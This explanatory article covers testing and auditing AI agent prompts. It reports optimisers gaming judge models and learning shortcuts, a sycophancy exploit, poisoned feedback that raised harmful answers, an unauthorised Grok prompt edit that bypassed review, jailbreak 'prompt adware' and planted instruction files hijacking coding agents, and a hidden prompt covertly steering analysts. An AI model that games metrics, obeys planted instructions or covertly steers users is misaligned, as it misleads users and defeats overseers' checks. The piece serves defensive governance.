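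GEPA raised the success rate of teams using the model Muse Spark 1.1 from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of agents that paid for a query fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. Malenfant then kept the optimised prompt fixed and changed the pattern. When which option was unsafe no longer depended on value, success fell to 12.5%. When the least valuable option was always unsafe, success fell to 0%. A rule to skip the most valuable option would produce that 0%, because the most valuable option was now always correct.

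A reader would fully understand a rule such as "Choose the second-highest value". It might look strange, but a perfect success rate would be a strong reason to keep it. The reader still couldn't tell from the wording whether the pattern would hold in the next set of cases.

Malenfant created the pattern on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such shortcuts are. But similar patterns could arise by accident. If every customer who returned wheels in the shop's 300 past requests had already ridden on them, an optimiser might add "Decline returns of wheels." The rule would pass the test set too, because those requests come from the same past orders, but it would wrongly reject a customer returning an unused pair.

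### Pleasing the judge

Models often do the scoring, which gives an optimiser another shortcut. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that had to identify defects and explain them, with a judge model checking the explanations. After one change to the prompt, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the system had adopted vocabulary that the judge rewarded. Its precision in identifying defects didn't change.

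An instruction to use certain terms looks like ordinary style guidance, so a person who read the new prompt might well have approved it. The developers discovered the problem only because they separately measured whether the defects were real. In another incident, corrupted labels led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules. A reviewer could have caught this by checking the deleted lines, but not by reading only the finished prompt.

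Developers sometimes limit how much of a prompt an optimiser may change at once, so that people can review each edit. Wahi distinguishes this from limiting how much the agent's behaviour changes. For example, changing "of order" to "of delivery" in the shop's prompt replaces one word but could alter many decisions, while adding a paragraph on politeness might alter none.

A limit on behaviour does give a mathematical guarantee. Let $g$ be the measured score minus the true score, and let $d$ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new outputs from the old ones. If the error in the score for any single output always lies within a range of width $M$, then

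$$
|g_{\text{new}}-g_{\text{old}}|\le M\sqrt{d/2}.
$$

Suppose the returns agent approved 50% of requests with the old prompt and approves 60% with the new one. The divergence per request is then about 0.02. When both scores run from 0 to 1, $M$ can be as large as 2, so even this modest change in behaviour can widen the gap between measured and true performance by up to 0.20, or 20 points.

Wahi also calculated an example with five possible outputs, in which a small adjustment stands in for a prompt edit. The flawed metric overrated a bad output that the model already produced half the time. The best adjustment by that metric raised the measured score from 0.75 to 0.87 but lowered the true score from 0.31 to 0.04. A small change in behaviour can exploit a flaw in the metric when the model already often produces the output that the metric overrates.

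### What a deletion test costs

The direct way to find out what an instruction does is to delete it and run the agent again. For a prompt $p$ with success rate $J(p)$, the effect of rule $i$ is

$$
\Delta_i=J(p)-J(p\setminus i)
$$

where $p\setminus i$ is the prompt without that rule. A positive value means that the rule helps. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, deleting the trivia would essentially restore the clean prompt and its 76%, so a test of this kind would have exposed the fault without anyone having to understand it.

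Suppose the shop's prompt has grown to 40 rules. To allow for chance, the shop runs each version on 100 tasks, three times each.

| Versions to test | Number of versions | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| The full prompt | 1 | 300 |
| Each rule deleted in turn | 40 | 12,000 |
| Each pair of rules deleted | 780 | 234,000 |
| Each group of three rules deleted | 9,880 | 2,964,000 |

Testing the deletion of each rule separately takes 12,000 rollouts, six times the shop's budget of 2,000. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, coding agents working without an instruction file cost between $0.13 and $1.15 per task, depending on the model. At those prices, testing single deletions would cost about $1,600 to $13,800, and testing pairs would cost about $30,000 to $269,000.

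Pairs matter because rules can duplicate each other. If one rule says to count the 30 days from delivery and another repeats it in different words, deleting either one may change nothing. A developer who concluded that both were useless and removed them would bring back the original mistake. The extra effect of a pair is

$$
I_{ij}=\Delta_{ij}-\Delta_i-\Delta_j
$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the loss from deleting both. If neither deletion matters alone and the two together cost five points, then $I_{ij}$ is five points.

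Even 234,000 rollouts might not be enough to detect this. With a success rate of about 70%, the standard error of a single deletion's effect on these tasks can be as high as 3.7 points. For a pair's extra effect, it can reach 5.3 points, which is larger than the five-point effect. Even if no rule had any effect, testing every deletion at the usual 5% level would be expected to give two false alarms among 40 single deletions and 39 among 780 pairs.

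The shop can get more information from fewer runs by testing prompts that each contain a random half of the rules. Every rollout then contributes to the estimate for all 40 rules. With 2,000 rollouts, about 1,000 include any given rule and 1,000 don't, which gives a standard error of about two points. But this measures what a rule does when half the others are missing, and the shop will never use such a prompt.

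Another option is to write tasks for each rule, as in the regression test for orders around €200. Ten requests per rule, run three times each, take 1,200 rollouts without the rules and 1,200 with the full prompt. This is enough to detect a rule that determines the outcome in most of its cases, but not one with a slight effect.

A deletion test also needs a sound metric. In the targeted sycophancy case, deleting the instruction to flatter believers lowers the reward that GEPA optimised, so a deletion test using that reward would make the exploit look like a valuable rule. Biddulph and Carroll's automatic shortening method keeps the exploit for the same reason, which is useful when the aim is to make the exploit easier to see. Deciding whether to remove the exploit requires a different measure, such as a specialist's judgement of the replies.

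### Tests that reading suggests

Reading a prompt can reduce the amount of testing needed by showing testers what to test. Someone who has read the sycophancy prompt can send the agent the same message twice, once with notes describing a trusting user and once with notes describing a sceptic. Testing fifty messages this way, with three runs of each version, takes 300 rollouts. A tester who hasn't read the prompt might never think of varying the notes. The shop could likewise test a suspicious rule about wheels with pairs of requests that differ only in whether the customer has used the wheels.

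Malenfant built a similar comparison into an optimiser called CREDIT. It uses pairs of games with identical visible text but different unsafe options, so no pattern in the text can predict the answer. It replays each game with and without the query and credits the query with the difference it makes. Malenfant ran it three times on each of five models, and the resulting prompts kept the agents querying under all three arrangements of the unsafe option. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed the whole sequence almost perfectly, while the smaller open-weight models often failed to use the warnings.

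A reviewing model has the same limits as a human reader. In PROCTOR, a system Wahi describes for checking prompt edits, mechanical checks can reject an edit that a reviewing model has approved, for instance if the edit breaks the required output format. Tests run after the edit can reveal a loss that the reviewing model missed.

PROCTOR's set-up includes canaries, which are cases with a deliberately wrong reference answer. The shop could add a return request from day 90 and record "approve" as the correct decision. An agent that follows the policy will decline the request and fail the test. If the agent passes, it may have had access to the stored answers, although an ambiguous request or a fault in the scoring code could produce the same result. The shop should keep canaries out of the main score, since they could otherwise push the optimiser towards instructions to approve returns on day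 90.

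## Who can change an agent's instructions and what record is kept

A reviewer can learn about an agent by reading or testing a prompt only if the agent is running that text. Suppose a customer complains in June that the returns agent declined a valid return on 3 March, and the prompt has changed five times since. To find the cause, the shop needs the text the model received that day and needs to know who or what put it there.

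A change reaches the live agent by a different path for each way of building prompts:

| Kind of change | Who or what proposes it | What approves it | Where the text is stored | How to find the live version later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand edit | A member of staff | A colleague's review, if the company requires one | A file in the code repository, or a settings page | The repository's history, if the edit went through it |
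| Template change | A developer, or a setting that turns a block on | Review of the template, but often nothing for a setting | The template, with settings kept elsewhere | Rebuild the text from the template and settings of that date |
| Optimiser run | A model | A score, and sometimes a person | A saved prompt or program | The saved file and the logs of the run |
| Agent's own edit | The agent | Another model call, a score or nothing | A memory, playbook or project file | Earlier copies of the file, if software keeps them |

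Hand edits to a prompt can have the best record, because most developers keep code in a version-control system such as Git, which stores every saved version of a file with its author and date. But Git records the prompt in the repository, which may differ from the one the server sends to the model, for example if an employee has edited it directly on the server.

A template can produce new text without anyone editing a prompt file. If the shop turns on its holiday block on 1 December, the customer gets different rules, but the template's history is unchanged. After an optimiser run, Git may list the developer who saved the result as its author, even if that person never read it. An agent that adds a lesson to its own playbook may keep no record of the earlier wording.

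### An unauthorised edit at xAI

Elon Musk's xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt for the bot on X. Grok then raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, even in replies on unrelated subjects. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its internal policies.

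xAI already had a review process for prompt changes. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), the person who made the edit got around it, and xAI did not disclose who that was. There must have been a way to change the live prompt without a reviewer's approval. A company can close such a gap by having its server reject any prompt that lacks a recorded approval.

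Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists the remedies xAI promised. The company would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from editing prompts without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed. Only the checks could prevent another such edit, while publication and monitoring help people notice one afterwards.

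This was the second such incident in three months. In February 2025, Grok briefly censored some sources, and xAI also blamed an unauthorised change (The Decoder, 2025). Soon after the May edit, Grok also questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust. xAI did not clarify at first whether the same edit was responsible, but later said it was. A public record of the instructions behind each answer would have let outsiders check for themselves.

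### What published prompts show and leave out

xAI's practice of publishing its prompts faced its first serious test in July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed them partly on a line in the system prompt that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that the line was not in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison recommended that it do so automatically whenever a new prompt went live. A later update to Willison's post mentions a possible interface bug, but this seems to concern the post's main subject, whether users could see another Grok prompt.

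Another change that month was better documented. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's views. xAI changed the prompts and published the details, so Willison could quote a new line beginning "Responses must stem from your independent analysis".

The repository has stayed online. xAI's GitHub page listed it as public in October 2025, and *grok-prompts by xai-org*, an entry in the SourcePulse software directory, still described it in May 2026. This doesn't prove that xAI has posted every later change, and the July case shows why that matters.

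Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a copy of a May 2025 article in The Verge, names xAI and Anthropic as two of the only major AI companies that had made their system prompts public. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude chat apps as dated release notes. Readers can compare successive versions of either company's prompts, but they have to trust that the company posted the text it actually used.

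Neither company publishes all the text its models receive. The files in xAI's repository are templates, so the text for a particular conversation also depends on what fills the slots and which conditions are met. Anthropic's notes on its chat apps don't cover the agents that other companies build on Claude, which have their own prompts.

A published system prompt may leave out the tool descriptions, which can be longer than the prompt itself. In the September 2025 version of Claude Code, they were about five times as long. A published prompt also usually lacks the user's settings and stored memories, the reason for each change, and the results of any tests.

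### Poisoned feedback in an optimiser run

The person who edited Grok's prompt needed access to it. When an optimiser writes the prompt, someone without that access can influence it by tampering with the examples or scores the optimiser learns from. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025; EACL 2026) measured this risk.

They started from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and ran TextGrad for 50 steps, with GPT-4.1 both answering the requests and rewriting the prompt. The training data were 100 harmful requests, and another 300 served as the test. With the original prompt, the model gave a harmful answer to 7% or 8% of the test requests. The table shows how far that rate rose at its worst point during optimisation:

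| What the attacker influenced | Change in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| The requests, with a helpfulness score as the metric | −2 points |
| The requests, with either of two other metrics | +16 and +18 points |
| The score itself | +48 points |
| The score itself, with a different optimiser | +45 points |
| Apparent feedback, without access to the real score | +23 points |
| Apparent feedback, with the proposed defence | +7 points |

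False feedback did far more harm than harmful requests alone. In the first row, the optimiser added safety instructions to the prompt in response to the harmful requests. The helpfulness score seems to have rewarded safe answers somewhat, and the other two metrics less so. A developer can make an optimiser easier to exploit by choosing a metric that ignores safety.

Zhao and colleagues report the highest rate from any of the 50 steps because a developer might stop at any of them. Using the highest rate exaggerates small effects. At a rate of 7%, the standard error on 300 requests is about 1.5 points, so the highest of 50 independent measurements would be about three points too high by chance. That could account for much of the seven points that remained with the defence, but very little of the 48.

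The 48-point rise is also close to a worst case, because the attacker controlled every score and every training request was harmful. When the attacker added false feedback to only a tenth of the data, the rate rose by ten points. All the results come from one model, which is now well behind the best models.

The proposed defence marks where a user's request ends and genuine feedback begins, so the rewriting model is less likely to confuse them. It did not lower the helpfulness score. It protects against false feedback inside a request but can't help if someone has taken over the scoring system. For that case, Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing several independent scores and investigating large disagreements, which they leave for future work.

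Some of the poisoned prompts told the model to disregard safety, which would have alarmed any reader. But poisoning can also produce ordinary-looking text. Suppose the bicycle shop used customers' ratings as its metric, and people with invalid claims gave every refusal the lowest mark. An optimiser might then add "Give the customer the benefit of the doubt", which a reviewer could easily approve. A record of where the ratings came from would give the reviewer a better chance of spotting the problem.

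### Stored instructions that other software can change

Any program with permission to edit a coding agent's instruction file can give the agent new standing instructions. The security company Check Point introduced the term "prompt adware" for software that does this for commercial ends (*Prompt Adware*, 2026). *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes how the company found an example called Haiou.

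Haiou is a free package for bypassing the safety restrictions in OpenAI's Codex. It also changes Codex's global instructions, so that an ordinary greeting can make the agent advertise a service that sells access to AI models. Check Point's researchers think the package is probably a way to find customers for that service, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026).

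The package had been on GitHub since July 2026, and 403 users had starred it by early November. Another tool for configuring Codex included it, so some people may have installed it without looking for it. Either way, the user approved an installation and probably never read the new instruction.

Drimel reports no sign that Haiou stole company data, and the advertised service isn't known to be malicious. The advertisement was also easy to see. The same method could add an instruction to favour one supplier's software when giving technical advice, which would be much harder to notice.

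The model may refuse such an instruction. When Check Point tried the method on Claude Code, the agent recognised the attempt and declined. But *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that planted instruction files took control of both Codex and Claude Code in tests by another security company, Forever Security.

Forever Security ran those tests after finding a planted AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file told a coding agent to install known malware. The company says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but it could not work out how the file got there. A project's Git history wouldn't show this, because it doesn't cover a Downloads folder, and it usually doesn't cover a user's global instructions either. Software could keep its own list of approved instruction files and warn the user when a new one appears or an approved one changes.

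### How far people follow a hidden instruction

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial of how a concealed preference affects people who work with an agent. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to study data from a fictional farming cooperative. They were asked to estimate how much an advice programme helped farms, then recommend whether to expand or end it.

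The work involved four choices of method, such as which measure of productivity to use, each with two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and another decided which final recommendation it would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a hidden system prompt gave the agent these positions. The prompt also instructed it to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

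On the four choices of method, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. The coin flip therefore shifted the share who chose a given option by about 72 percentage points, from about 14% when the agent favoured the alternative to about 86% when it favoured that option.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the full paper on the trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, puts it at 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the sides assigned for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. That analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86% figure.

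When the analysts justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent. None suspected that anyone had assigned it a side. Both options were reasonable, so a colleague checking the choices for errors would have found little wrong, but reading the agent's hidden prompt would have revealed the cause immediately.

The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, and many probably had no view when the agent gave its own, so the 86% doesn't mean that the agent usually overcame a firm opinion. In 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched. The trial also used a single task with artificial data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started.

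The agent still picked the same five options in 91% of runs when it wasn't assigned a side. Deleting the hidden instruction would therefore not have removed the model's own preferences, which don't appear in any prompt.

*Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (Lasser, 2026) suggests that inspecting a company's system prompt may soon be the most insightful way to check whether the company follows its stated values. An inspection could reveal an instruction like the one in Anthropic's trial, if the inspector sees the prompt actually in use. It would miss preferences that come from training, which Lasser describes as much less transparent.

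### What a useful record holds

For every version of a prompt, the shop could keep six entries. The examples are invented.

| Entry | Example for the returns agent | Why the shop needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Full rendered text | Everything the model received as standing instructions, including tool descriptions and text from the framework | A template alone doesn't show which blocks were on |
| Author | GEPA run 12, which a named developer started | The person who saved the file may not have written it |
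| Data and metric | 200 requests from January, with staff decisions as the correct answers | False or biased feedback can shape the text |
| Model version | The dated names of the agent's model and the rewriting model | The same text can have different effects on another model |
| Test results | 74 of 100 requests correct, compared with 70 for the old prompt, and all cases near €200 correct | A later reader can see what the shop checked |
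| Approver | The head of customer service, on 28 February, after reading every changed line | Someone has to answer for the decision |

The record also has to show which version of the prompt each call used. One way is to compute a fingerprint of the rendered text, a short code that changes if even one character does. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 64-character code for a prompt of any length. The software that calls the model would log the fingerprint with the time of the call and store each distinct text once. At 5,000 calls a day, full copies of a 1,600-character prompt would take up 8 megabytes a day, while the fingerprints would take up 0.32 megabytes.

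To investigate the complaint about 3 March, the shop would look up the call, find its fingerprint and open the matching text. If the text contained "within 30 days of the order", the shop would use the author entry to find the optimiser run that produced it. It might then find from the data entry that staff had counted from the wrong date in some of the January decisions. If the fingerprint matched no approved version, the shop would know that someone had bypassed the review.

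This works only if the person or program that edits the prompt can't also edit the log, so an agent that writes its own instructions should have no access to the log. If the agent makes hundreds of small edits, nobody can approve each one in advance, but a person could approve limits on them. For example, the agent might be allowed to add lessons about searching for orders but not to change the €200 rule. The approver entry would then name that person and the limits.

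Rendered text can contain customers' names or details from earlier conversations. The shop could store these values separately from the fixed instructions and delete them sooner. It would then fingerprint only the fixed part, because otherwise almost every call would have a different fingerprint.
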